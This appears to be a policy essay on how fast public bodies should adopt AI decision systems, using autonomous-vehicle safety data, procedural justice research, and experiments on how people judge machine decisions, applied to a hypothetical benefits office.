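- Regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are almost perfect. Drivers adopt them faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

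The wait leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them. This is because, in the model, drivers replace their cars slowly, so a late start postpones the benefits for decades, and self-driving cars improve by driving, so keeping them off the road slows their progress.

Neither feature applies easily to a benefits office. An office can move all its claims to a new system in a day, and a language model does not improve by reading claims unless someone checks its decisions and corrects it. The developer also releases new versions whether or not the office has used the old one. A two-year delay therefore causes roughly two years of avoidable harm, without the compounding that makes the RAND numbers so large.

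Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, though RAND says this did not influence the work. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and she did not conclude that regulators should admit cars as soon as they beat the average driver. Governments have to weigh the risk of such a backlash against the harm caused by delay.

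Waymo, the American robotaxi company, publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. By these figures, every 100 million miles driven by people instead of Waymo's cars result in about 310 more injury crashes.

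Waymo has an interest in the result, but an outside analysis points the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report much more minor crashes than human drivers did, so the researchers removed every incident that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, along with duplicates. This left 22 percent of 736 crashes. On this basis, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers. The gap was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo's cars drove few miles, they crashed 4 percent more often. The institute could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because only Waymo discloses its mileage.

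In November 2026 California banned Waymo from freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt at the closure and no car hit anything, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California.

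Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82 percent figure cannot show whether its cars are safer there, or whether California's ban is causing injuries. The order stopped the company from driving on freeways, where the evidence is weak, but let it keep driving on ordinary streets, where the evidence is strong.

The benefits office could face the same situation. Suppose 90,000 of its claims come from employees and 10,000 from self-employed people with irregular income. Officials get 12 percent of both groups' claims wrong. The system gets 5 percent of employees' claims and 25 percent of self-employed people's claims wrong, or 7 percent overall. Using it for everyone would avoid 5,000 errors a year, but using it only for employees would avoid 6,300, because delaying it for self-employed claimants would spare them 1,300 errors a year.

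### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

A family that wrongly loses its food aid goes just as hungry whether an official or software made the mistake, so many people object to holding machines to a stricter standard than humans. Suppose an office decides 100,000 cases a year, and its staff get 12 percent of them wrong. A system with a 7 percent error rate is available, but the office will not use it until the rate falls to 2 percent, which takes the developer three years. Over that time, claimants suffer 15,000 more errors than they would have with the system, so a standard meant to protect them leaves them worse off.

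Philosophers debating double standards for AI have mostly focused on transparency, asking whether a system must explain its decisions better than a person would have to. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) extend the debate to accuracy and go further than most critics of the double standard. They argue that a hospital may sometimes be right to use a system that is less accurate than its clinicians, because a cheaper system frees money for other patients and a faster one can catch a deadly disease in time to treat it.

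The argument is strong for a benefits office with a long queue. Imagine the system gets 13 percent of claims wrong, slightly more than the officials, but cuts the wait by 30 days. It deprives claimants of 90,000 days of support a year through 1,000 extra errors, but it saves them 1.8 million days of waiting. Even if a day's wait is only a quarter as harmful as a lost day of support, the faster system does much less harm.

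Adding up harms in this way is disputed. Mainz and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a cheaper, slightly less accurate test for stomach cancer and spends the savings on treating broken ankles. More people may benefit, but many philosophers would reject the trade because they think a small gain for many people cannot justify a grave loss for a few. In the benefits office, some of the 1,000 families might lose their homes during the 90 days, while most of the others would merely get their money a month earlier. Mainz and colleagues leave the dispute open but note that their argument still works when the savings go towards preventing or treating harms at least as serious.

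Defenders of a stricter standard for machines can reasonably point to uncertainty. An office has years of audits showing roughly how often its staff make mistakes, but it knows the system's error rate only from a test. Language models that did well on complete unemployment claims did badly when a file lacked a required fact, so a system that errs 7 percent of the time in a test could err 13 percent of the time in the office. It is therefore sensible to require the system to beat staff by some margin, but only until its error rate in real use has been measured. An office that has checked 50,000 of the system's real decisions and still holds it to a stricter standard than its staff needs another reason.

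It also matters which people an AI system is compared with. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of all drivers, including drunk and half-asleep ones, and says the data do not yet allow a similar comparison with sober drivers or taxi drivers. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi may gain less than 82 percent. Mainz and colleagues suggest comparing a system with the best person who could reasonably have made the decision. For the benefits office, that is probably whoever would have handled the claim, or a more experienced colleague if one has time. If such a person is available, holding the system to a standard above the staff average is not a double standard.

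### When one mistake repeats

Different officials make different errors. One misreads a pay slip and another forgets a deadline. If one of 100 officials misunderstands a rule, about 1,000 claimants a year are at risk, but a system that misunderstands it can refuse everyone the rule applies to. In the test of nested safety rules, Claude Opus 4.6 failed the same seven cases on every retry, whereas an official who got such a case wrong might get the next one right.

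Three Waymo cars made the same mistake at the Burlingame road closure, though this is weak evidence about how common repeated errors are.

An average error rate can hide this risk. Suppose the system has a one-in-ten chance each year of a hidden fault that wrongly refuses an extra 30,000 claimants. That adds an average of 3,000 errors a year, so the system's advantage over the officials falls from 5,000 errors to 2,000. If the fault wrongly refused an extra 60,000 claimants, the system would make more errors than the officials on average, even though it would make fewer in nine years out of ten. A one-year trial would probably miss the fault.

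A mass error can also harm each person more. If the appeals office can hear 6,000 cases a year, 30,000 wrong refusals would take five years to clear, and the families last in the queue would go without support far longer than the 90 days in the earlier calculation.

An advantage of repeated errors is that an office can correct them together. Once someone finds the fault, the office can search its records for every claim it affected and reverse those decisions in a week. It can't search this way for the 12,000 claims that officials got wrong for hundreds of different reasons. California similarly took a whole fleet of driverless cars off the freeways with a single order. But this only works if someone is looking for the fault, and the insurance institute judged the federal crash-reporting system too poor to continuously monitor many more driverless cars.

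### Who pays

The 5,000 errors that the benefits office could avoid are a net figure. Suppose the officials and the system both get the same 4,000 claims wrong. Replacing the officials then corrects 8,000 of their errors and introduces 3,000 new ones. The change leaves those 3,000 families worse off, because an official would have decided their claims correctly. If most of them are self-employed, or speak little English, the office has reduced its total errors while shifting some of them onto a smaller group.

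This is a serious objection to a quick switch, but delay also harms people. Officials will keep making errors on the claims of 8,000 families that the system would have decided correctly, and there is no good reason for those families to bear the errors either. The office can often reduce the conflict by having officials keep deciding the kinds of claim that the system handles badly.

One group is more visible than the other. A family that the new system wrongly refuses can point to the system, and a journalist can find similar cases. A family that an official wrongly refuses during a delay has no way of knowing that the new system would have approved its claim. A manager who launches the system will have to answer for the 3,000, while one who postpones it is unlikely to hear from any of the 8,000. Managers therefore have a reason to wait even when waiting does more harm. An office could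 correct for this by publishing the number of errors it expects during each year of delay next to the number it expects from the system.

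## Does fair treatment make people accept decisions?

A manager may delay a better system because the public might reject its decisions. Procedural justice theory is the best-known account of why people accept decisions they dislike. According to the theory, people who are treated fairly come to see an authority as legitimate and therefore obey it. There is strong evidence that people care how an authority treats them, but much weaker evidence that better treatment makes them see it as more legitimate. When Swedish researchers directly compared the effects of outcome and procedure, getting the desired outcome mattered much more.

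### How the theory began

In the 1980s New Jersey tried to speed up its civil courts by sending car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, a simple hearing whose result either side could reject, but cases took longer. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, explains that the share of these cases ending in a private settlement fell from 92 percent to 45 percent because people who would have settled chose a hearing instead. When researchers asked them why, they most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning or saving money.

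The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began studying this preference in the 1970s. They asked American students to imagine disputes and judge several ways of settling them, described without words such as "judge" or "lawyer". A strong majority thought it fairest for a neutral person to decide after hearing an advocate for each side. Thibaut and Walker distinguished decision control, which is power over the outcome, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments the decider hears. Someone who goes to court gives up decision control but keeps process control. Thibaut and Walker thought people value process control because it helps them get a good result.

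In 1988 the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different reason. People depend on groups that could neglect or exclude them, so they look for signs of where they stand. Tyler and Meares (2014) explain that people learn from their treatment how an authority views them and the groups they belong to. If Lind and Tyler are right, a claimant whom an office hears politely and then ignores may still feel that it treated her fairly, whereas Thibaut and Walker's explanation implies that the hearing is worthless to her once she realises that it could not change anything.

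Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) turned this research into a theory of obedience. In this theory, fair treatment makes people more likely to see authorities as legitimate, which makes them more willing to obey, even when they are unlikely to be punished. In Tyler's repeated surveys of people in the Chicago area, early views of the police and courts predicted later obedience better than early obedience predicted later views.

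### The four elements of fair treatment

Researchers usually divide procedural justice into four elements, which a benefits office could provide as follows:

- Voice is the chance to speak, and be heard, before the authority decides. A claimant whose June income looks too high can explain that it included a one-off payment for unused holiday.
- Neutrality means deciding by the facts and the rules, without prejudice. The office asks a claimant with a foreign surname for the same documents as everyone else.
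- Respect means treating people with dignity whatever they have done. An official who notices a missing pay slip asks for it without implying that the claimant is hiding something.
- Trustworthy motives are a real concern for people's welfare, which the authority shows partly by explaining its reasons. A refusal letter sets out the income calculation and mentions another programme for which the family may qualify.

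The studies below all concern human authorities, and separate experiments have examined how people react when a machine decides.

### The dispute over cause and effect

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the theory in an exchange with Tyler in the Annual Review of Law and Social Science (2017). They accepted that people who feel fairly treated by the police tend to see them as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate tend to obey the law. But they argued that nobody had shown that changing how the police treat people changes their beliefs or behaviour.

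An earlier dispute shows why survey correlations cannot settle this question. Using a 1987 survey, James Gibson found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy, and 0.15 between perceived legitimacy and acceptance of a decision. The correlation between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Gibson concluded that people who already trust an institution judge its procedures to be fair. Tyler and a colleague replied that the figures fitted their theory. If fairness affects acceptance only by raising legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be about 0.42 × 0.15, or 0.06, close to Gibson's 0.05.

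The arithmetic is right, but it fits Gibson's explanation equally well. If legitimacy causes both the fairness ratings and the acceptance, the expected correlation between them is also 0.42 × 0.15. MacCoun judged that causation almost certainly runs in both directions.

In 2017 Tyler conceded that there was little research on this in policing, but he argued that large literatures in social psychology and management made the theory plausible enough to act on. Nagin and Telep replied that both sides now agreed the evidence was thin but differed over how plainly to tell policymakers so. Tyler and his colleagues had also argued in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing* (2015) that the alternative, relying mainly on punishment, had not solved the public's distrust of the police after decades of use.

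After reviewing newer studies, Nagin and Telep (2020) argued in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* that history, culture, community and family shape people's views of the police over a lifetime, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change them. They also doubted that courtesy prevents theft or violence, because most people think those acts are wrong whatever they think of the police. They still considered fair treatment valuable, even if it does not reduce crime.

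Acceptance and compliance may also need separate explanations. In a California survey that MacCoun describes, people's acceptance of a police or court decision was associated with trust in the authority (0.46) and fair treatment (0.32). Their associations with directly measured compliance were much weaker (0.12 and 0.06). A benefits claimant who says a refusal was fair may still not report her next pay rise.

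### Training police officers to be fair

The best way to test cause and effect is to change how officials behave and see what follows. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) describes such an experiment in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned half of 120 high-crime streets to officers who had taken a five-day course in the four elements, and the other half to officers who had taken only a half-day course on tactics for policing such streets and collecting data for the study. Twenty-eight officers took part, and the experiment ran for nine months in each city.

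Observers who did not know which officers had taken the training course rode along on 129 shifts, and they saw the trained officers listen more, act more neutrally and show more respect. The trained officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets was 14 percent lower than it would have been if it had followed the trend on the other streets. Residents there were less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force.

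But residents of the two groups of streets did not differ significantly in how fair or legitimate they thought the police were. The theory holds that fair policing reduces crime because people come to see the police as legitimate, and here crime fell without that change. Some of the fall may not be real, because officers who make fewer arrests may also write fewer crime reports. Calls from the public, which do not depend on officers' reports, fell by 9 percent, which could be due to chance. However, Cambridge had few arrests in either group and still had a larger than average fall in recorded crime.

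The trial may have missed a small effect on legitimacy. It could reliably detect differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the two measured differences were about half that size, one favouring the trained officers and the other the untrained ones. The trained officers provided only about half of the police time on their streets, so many residents may have dealt mainly with untrained officers. A benefits office that made its refusal letters kinder but left its phone line unchanged would have the same problem.

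A much larger trial in Mexico City tested whether training changes officers. In *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025) randomly invited 966 of 1,854 officers to a three-day course. About 80 days later, the trained officers scored 4.8 percent higher than the others on a survey of the four elements, enough to move an officer from the middle of the group to about the 70th percentile.

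Canales and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to 488 officers to check how they behaved, not only their attitudes. In one scene, an actor asked for help with a stranger who was photographing houses and cars. Trained officers treated both the accuser and the accused more fairly, though the effect was smaller among officers who patrolled dangerous areas. The trial is good evidence that an institution can teach its staff to treat people fairly, but the researchers did not measure whether the city's residents came to see the police as more legitimate.

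### Which comes first, fairness or legitimacy?

Repeated surveys of the same people are one way to study the order of cause and effect without an experiment. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) surveyed 617 people in Baltimore three times, most of them in high-crime areas. People who thought the police were fair in one survey were not clearly more likely to feel obliged to obey them in the next. There was some sign of the reverse, since people who felt obliged to obey in the second survey rated the police as fairer in the third. But this pattern did not appear between the first two surveys, so the study is only weak support for Gibson's view. It is stronger evidence against the large effects that single surveys seem to show.

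Experiments with imagined encounters support the theory more. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop, with descriptions that varied how well the officer treated the driver. Better treatment raised perceived legitimacy but did not affect whether people said they would comply. Placebo tests and participants' explanations of their answers made the researchers doubt that the descriptions had changed people's views only in the way the theory assumes.

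In a doctoral thesis, Posch found that fair treatment raises police legitimacy. The thesis drew on a randomised trial in Scotland and several online experiments in Britain and the United States. The effect seemed to work through people's sense of their own power rather than their social identity, which is closer to Thibaut and Walker's explanation than to Lind and Tyler's.

These results are compatible if fair treatment changes how people judge a recent encounter but has little effect on views they have held for years. We would expect this if Nagin and Telep are right about lifelong influences. A claimant may feel better about a refusal because someone listened to her but still distrust the benefits office.

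### Getting the outcome you wanted

Whether people accept a decision also depends on what is decided. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments in Sweden that varied how a decision was made and whether people got the result they preferred. Most used imagined decisions, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to charity or spend on a class party. A vote, representatives or an expert decided how to use it, sometimes through a deliberately unfair version of the procedure.

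In all 27 experiments, people were more willing to accept a decision when they got the outcome they wanted. A better procedure had a statistically significant effect on acceptance in only seven. Even in those, the outcome usually had at least twice as large an effect.

Esaiasson and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults, using a proposed local ban on begging. They put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and traced the effects step by step:

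1. People rated a decision by referendum 0.12 fairer than the same decision by the local council.
2. Each full point of perceived fairness went with 0.47 more acceptance, so the referendum should have raised acceptance by about 0.06.
3. The referendum also had a small negative effect that did not run through fairness, which left a total gain of about 0.02. This could be chance.
4. People who got the outcome they wanted rated the procedure 0.26 fairer, although it was the same procedure. This raised acceptance by 0.12.
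5. Getting the desired outcome also raised acceptance directly by 0.30, for a total of 0.42.

Surveys find a close link between perceived fairness and acceptance partly because people who like a decision tend both to accept it and to call the procedure fair.

Other evidence suggests that procedure matters more. MacCoun reports on American litigants who could either accept an arbitrator's award or go to trial, a real choice with money at stake. Their choice was more closely associated with how fair they thought the hearing was (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). But litigants may have rated the hearing as fairer partly because they were pleased with the award, and the size of an award alone doesn't show whether it pleased them.

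Esaiasson and colleagues warn that their results concern policies that affect many people, and that procedure may matter more when an authority decides one person's case. Their findings therefore apply more directly to the decision to introduce an AI system than to its decisions on individual claims. Fair procedures may also build trust over a longer period than an experiment can cover.

If outcomes matter this much, a more accurate system could still be less popular. In the earlier example of 1,000 families, of whom 600 qualified for food aid, the staff refused 420 and the more accurate system refused 460. Most of the difference came from refusing families whom the staff would have paid by mistake. Those families had no right to the money, but they would be unlikely to welcome the change. A system that mainly reduced wrong refusals would please more people, including those with the best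 reason to object. MacCoun describes an experiment in which people who received independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair however well the court had run the trial. A family that is refused aid but knows its income is below the limit is in a similar position.

### When fair treatment pacifies people

The better fair treatment works at making people accept decisions, the more useful it is to an authority that wants them to accept bad ones. MacCoun recounts a case in which lawyers had agreed a settlement without their clients present. One lawyer warned that his client might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. It may have been a good deal for her, but her story had no effect on its terms.

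Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by having an experimenter set students' workload on a task. One group had no say. A second group gave its views before the experimenter decided, and he then eased the schedule. He told the third group that his decision was final, invited their comments anyway and then confirmed it. This group still rated the procedure as fairer and felt more in control than the group with no say. Thibaut and Walker's explanation would not predict this, since the students knew that their comments could not change his decision.

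Having a say can also mislead people about their chances. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) found in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that people who have a say in a decision come to think they will get what they want.

An institution can rely on good manners to make a contested policy acceptable, as Chicago's police did. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher, 2019) describes how the police superintendent, Garry McCarthy, had officers explain to pedestrians why they were stopping them, which he called "selling" the stop. He summed up the approach as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it." Recorded street stops roughly tripled in his first two years. Thacher objects that courtesy does not settle whether the police should have stopped those people. Milwaukee's police department also wanted more stops, but it told officers to prefer warnings to tickets and to avoid intrusive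 searches, so that each stop imposed less on the person.

A benefits office could pacify its claimants without intending to. Suppose it wrongly refuses food aid to 7,000 families a year, and 3,500 of them appeal successfully. It then rewrites its letters in a warmer tone, and 700 of the families who would have won decide not to appeal. Complaints fall and satisfaction may rise, so an office that judges its letters by satisfaction alone would count the change as a success, even though 700 more families go without food aid they are entitled to.

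The best protection is for claimants' explanations to affect decisions. An office can record how often an explanation changes the result and have auditors check a sample of the cases where it didn't. Hearing from claimants can also make decisions more accurate. The language models tested on Colorado's unemployment rules often denied claims when a required fact was missing, and claimants can often supply that fact if asked.

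### What follows for the speed of change

None of the four elements of fair treatment concerns how fast an institution changes. An office could introduce a system in a month and still call every claimant before refusing them, while a five-year rollout might never give claimants a chance to explain their income. The more fair treatment reduces the damage from a fast launch, the less damage a delay can prevent.

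Fair treatment still takes preparation. The officers in the police trials trained for three to five days, and an office would also have to rewrite its letters and staff a phone line. If it refused 40,000 of its 100,000 claims a year and made a 20-minute call before each refusal, the calls would take about 13,300 hours, or eight or nine full-time staff. New Jersey's experience suggests that an office should expect many people to accept the offer and should hire enough staff before it launches the system. The need for staff is a good reason to delay the launch until they are in place, but not to wait for public approval.

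The harm from treating people badly at the start may be hard to undo. The trainers in Mexico City taught officers to think of public trust as a bank account, in which good encounters make small deposits and bad ones make large withdrawals. The trial did not test that idea, but if it is right, an office should have the phone line ready when it launches a system.

An office might also delay to consult the public about whether to introduce the system at all. In a separate survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson and colleagues found that politicians who listened and explained themselves won more acceptance than politicians who followed majority opinion. But people who disliked the decision were reluctant to believe that anyone had listened to them. A year of consultation could find faults in the system that the office had missed, but it would probably not persuade many of the people who opposed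 it from the beginning.

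## How do people judge decisions made by machines?

In experiments, people usually rate a decision as less fair when a machine makes it than when an official does, even though the case and the result are the same. This fairness gap is modest in most experiments, and an office can close much of it by giving people a specific reason for the decision. However, benefit claimants are warier of machines than other people, and researchers have hardly tested whether the speed of introduction affects these judgments.

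### The same case with a different judge

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which respondents read a short story about a case and rate the decision. Researchers randomly vary whether a person or a machine decides, so any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the change of decider.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) used this method with 1,710 Americans in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Each respondent read one of three stories about John Smith. He was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said arrived with a smudged lens, was denied bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. In some versions John could speak before the decision. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for it. In some versions the decider followed a flowchart that anyone could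 retrace, and in others its method was too complex to describe simply. Every version described the decider as highly competent.

Respondents rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair, on a scale from 1 to 7, when an algorithm decided. The gap did not clearly depend on the stakes, since the difference between the estimates for the camera (0.35) and the prison sentence (0.56) could be chance. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58, or about a tenth of the scale. In the Swedish begging experiment, getting the desired outcome affected fairness ratings more than twice as much.

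In the second experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 and an understandable method by 0.30. Together they raised it by about as much as using an algorithm had lowered it. Respondents therefore saw an algorithm that gave John a hearing and used the flowchart as no less fair than a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

This comparison gives the algorithm something the human judge lacks, and most of the gap returns if the judge also listens and explains. Offsetting is therefore most useful where officials now decide from paper files and explain their decisions poorly. A hearing may also raise ratings less when a machine decides. It raised the rating by 0.23 for the algorithm and 0.36 for the human judge, and the first experiment showed a larger difference in the same direction, but neither difference was statistically significant.

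Chen and colleagues also asked respondents what they believed about the decider, and estimated how much of the gap each belief explained:

- Beliefs about how often the decider was right explained 29 percent.
- Beliefs about whether the decider had considered all the facts explained 27 percent.
- Beliefs about whether the decider understood John's perspective explained 12 percent.
- Beliefs about whether John felt able to make his case explained 2 percent.

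If these estimates are right, people mostly doubt the machine's competence, and proof of its accuracy could narrow the gap. But the researchers randomly assigned whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, not what respondents believed about the decider, so the percentages depend on an assumption that the researchers call strong and cannot verify. Someone may guess that an algorithm is inaccurate because they find it unfair. Many respondents also believed the algorithm was less accurate than a human even after reading that it was highly accurate, so an office that just announces a low error rate may not convince people.

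### A reason for this person

Public bodies usually explain a refusal by letter. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested what the letter should contain. They showed 4,250 Germans decisions on three matters: an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and admission to a master's degree. Each decision carried either an official's signature or a sentence saying it was fully automated.

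The letters came in five versions, which differed in how they explained the decision. In the daycare case, the first gave no reason for the refusal, and the second said only that the office had followed the applicable regulations. The third stated the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the centres the mother chose. The fourth added that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home. The fifth stated the rule and the cause of the refusal, which was that none of her chosen centres had a free place.

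The table shows how fair respondents found each letter, on a 7-point scale, compared with an official's letter that gave no reason. The figures come from Henning and Langenbach's statistical model, which combines the three decisions.

| Reason in the letter | Official decides | Machine decides | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
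| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
| Rule, and the cause in this case | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

Giving a reason specific to the person cut the gap by about two thirds. A machine's letter with such a reason also scored higher than an official's letter that only stated the rule. The gap almost vanished for university admission (below 0.1) but remained at 0.26 to 0.36 for daycare, which was too large to be due to chance.

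In Chen and colleagues' experiments, making the method understandable improved people's views of the human judge about as much as their views of the algorithm, so it did not narrow the gap. The likely explanation is that their respondents learned that John could work out how each factor had counted, whereas the letter in the German experiment told the mother what had happened in her case. A flowchart of the method is probably of little use to a family refused food aid if the office has not said which pay slip it relied on.

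In the table, the sentence about applicable regulations raised the rating by 0.40 for the official and 0.30 for the machine, even though it gave the mother no information. People's ratings are therefore a poor test of whether a reason is good. A language model can write a fluent, specific reason for a wrong decision, and an office could use one to close the fairness gap without correcting any errors. A specific reason does at least let the claimant see what to dispute, such as a recorded June income of $3,100 when she earned $2,100.

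### What people care about most

An office with a limited budget has to choose between improving accuracy, adding human oversight and explaining decisions better. Researchers study such choices by asking people to rate many versions of a system, with several features varied at random, and estimating how much each feature changes the ratings.

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin asked about 600 Americans to each rate 30 public decisions about potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services or parole. One group rated decisions made by people and the other rated decisions made by a computer program. Respondents used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

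Each 10-percentage-point increase in the error rate lowered the program's rating by about 11 points. Telling citizens that a program made the decision raised its rating by 23 points, and hiring a professional to oversee it raised the rating by 34. By these estimates, people rate an overseen program that is wrong 40 percent of the time about as highly as an unsupervised one that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Perhaps they assumed that the professional would correct the errors. The experiments on officials who receive AI advice suggest that this often doesn't happen, so oversight could lead people to accept a bad system without making it better.

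Oversight mattered most for serious decisions. Compared with telling citizens about the program, it added 19 points for parole but only 2 for potholes, and the 2-point gain could be due to chance.

British respondents put more weight on accuracy. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked them to choose between systems in which officials and AI together process visas or parking permits. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, but it did little to make up for faults such as inaccuracy. When officials had wide discretion over parking permits, respondents preferred less human input. According to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, people worried about both human bias and AI, and cared more about cost and accuracy than about human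 involvement.

In Haim and Yogev's *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025), 1,213 adults in the United States judged proposed algorithms that varied in nine ways. Explanations, notice, the option of a hearing and human involvement are all procedural safeguards, and each made an algorithm more acceptable. Policy area mattered most for whether respondents found a proposal acceptable or fair, and accuracy mattered most for whether they thought it efficient.

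Officials may care more than the public does about transparency and human discretion in algorithmic decisions. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) describes experiments on child protection with 842 top-level Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens. Both safeguards raised perceived legitimacy, and the effects were larger among the administrators. If managers elsewhere are similar, those who rely on their own reactions will overestimate how much these safeguards reassure the public.

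Human involvement seems most important when a decision sets political priorities. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 people about the European Union's annual budget. Respondents tended to see a budget decided by AI alone as illegitimate. When politicians chose among the AI's suggestions, people rated the process and the results about as highly as under the existing system, but considered the existing system more democratic. Setting a budget means deciding who gets what, so this result is weak evidence of how people would judge software that checks whether a family's income is below a limit set by parliament.

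### Why accuracy wins in some studies and procedure in others

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of error rates that researchers test. In Waldman and Martin's study, raising a program's error rate from 10 to 50 percent lowered its rating by about 43 points, more than the 34-point effect of oversight. If they had varied the error rate only from 10 to 20 percent, the effect of accuracy would have been 11 points, and oversight would have looked three times as important as accuracy even though people's opinions were the same.

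Real improvements in accuracy are usually small. In the hypothetical benefits office, the system's error rate is five percentage points lower than the officials', which by Waldman and Martin's estimate would raise its legitimacy rating by about 5 points on the slider. The improvement would spare 5,000 families a year from an error but hardly affect how legitimate the system looks, while a notice about the program would have four times the effect.

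People's judgments also depend on what they are asked. Haim and Yogev's respondents rated the same proposals for acceptability, fairness and efficiency, and accuracy mattered most only for efficiency. People asked whether a system works well are likely to talk about errors, while those asked whether it treats people fairly are likely to talk about hearings and explanations. If a description is vague about accuracy, people may also take good procedure as a sign of accuracy, since an office that listens to claimants seems more likely to get the facts right.

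### Claimants and everyone else

Most people who answer these surveys will not have their own claims decided by the machine. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with non-claimants in three studies with 3,249 people.

The first study included 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were claiming benefits. Officials took eight weeks to decide a claim. An AI system was between one and six weeks faster, but it wrongly rejected between 5 and 30 percent more claims. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, respondents rated their preference from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrong rejections to save a week. Claimants' ratings were on average 5.9 points lower than other respondents'.

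About half of the respondents answered as if they belonged to the other group. People who were not claiming benefits overestimated claimants' support for the AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' support by 4.8 points.

The second study concerned Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, which nearly half of the 1,462 respondents were receiving. Officials took four weeks, while the AI was up to three weeks faster but made up to 20 percent more wrong rejections. Respondents would accept 5 percentage points more wrong rejections to save a week, twice the American figure. Claimants' support for the AI was again lower, by 5.7 points. When the AI was as fast and accurate as the officials, the average answer was 45, slightly in favour of the officials.

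This time Dong and colleagues paid respondents for guessing the other group's answers correctly. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' support, by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses were off by less than a point, which could be chance. Knowing a claimant, having claimed other benefits or expecting to claim soon did not clearly improve non-claimants' guesses. Officials who try to imagine what claimants want are therefore likely to overestimate their support for AI.

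Some British respondents also read that claimants could appeal the AI's decision to an official. They believed it, but their preferences barely changed, and the small difference could be due to chance. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary by the researchers' institution, the Max Planck Society, describes a slight rise in trust, but the paper's figures do not clearly support this.

The finding by Dong and colleagues seems to conflict with that of Horvath and colleagues, who found that an appeals system made AI more acceptable. This may be because Horvath and colleagues had people choose between systems, whereas Dong and colleagues asked whether an official or the AI should decide. Claimants can already challenge an official's decision, so a right of appeal only gives the AI a safeguard that the official already has. An appeal also comes after the refusal, when the family has already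 lost income.

In the third study, in December 2024, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI systems. Respondents read that officials took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30 percent of claims. Claimants and non-claimants both cared far more about errors than about waiting. Halving the wait made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a system, but claimants only 11 points more likely. Raising the share of wrong rejections from 30 to 45 percent made non-claimants 64 points less likely to choose it and claimants 58 points less likely.

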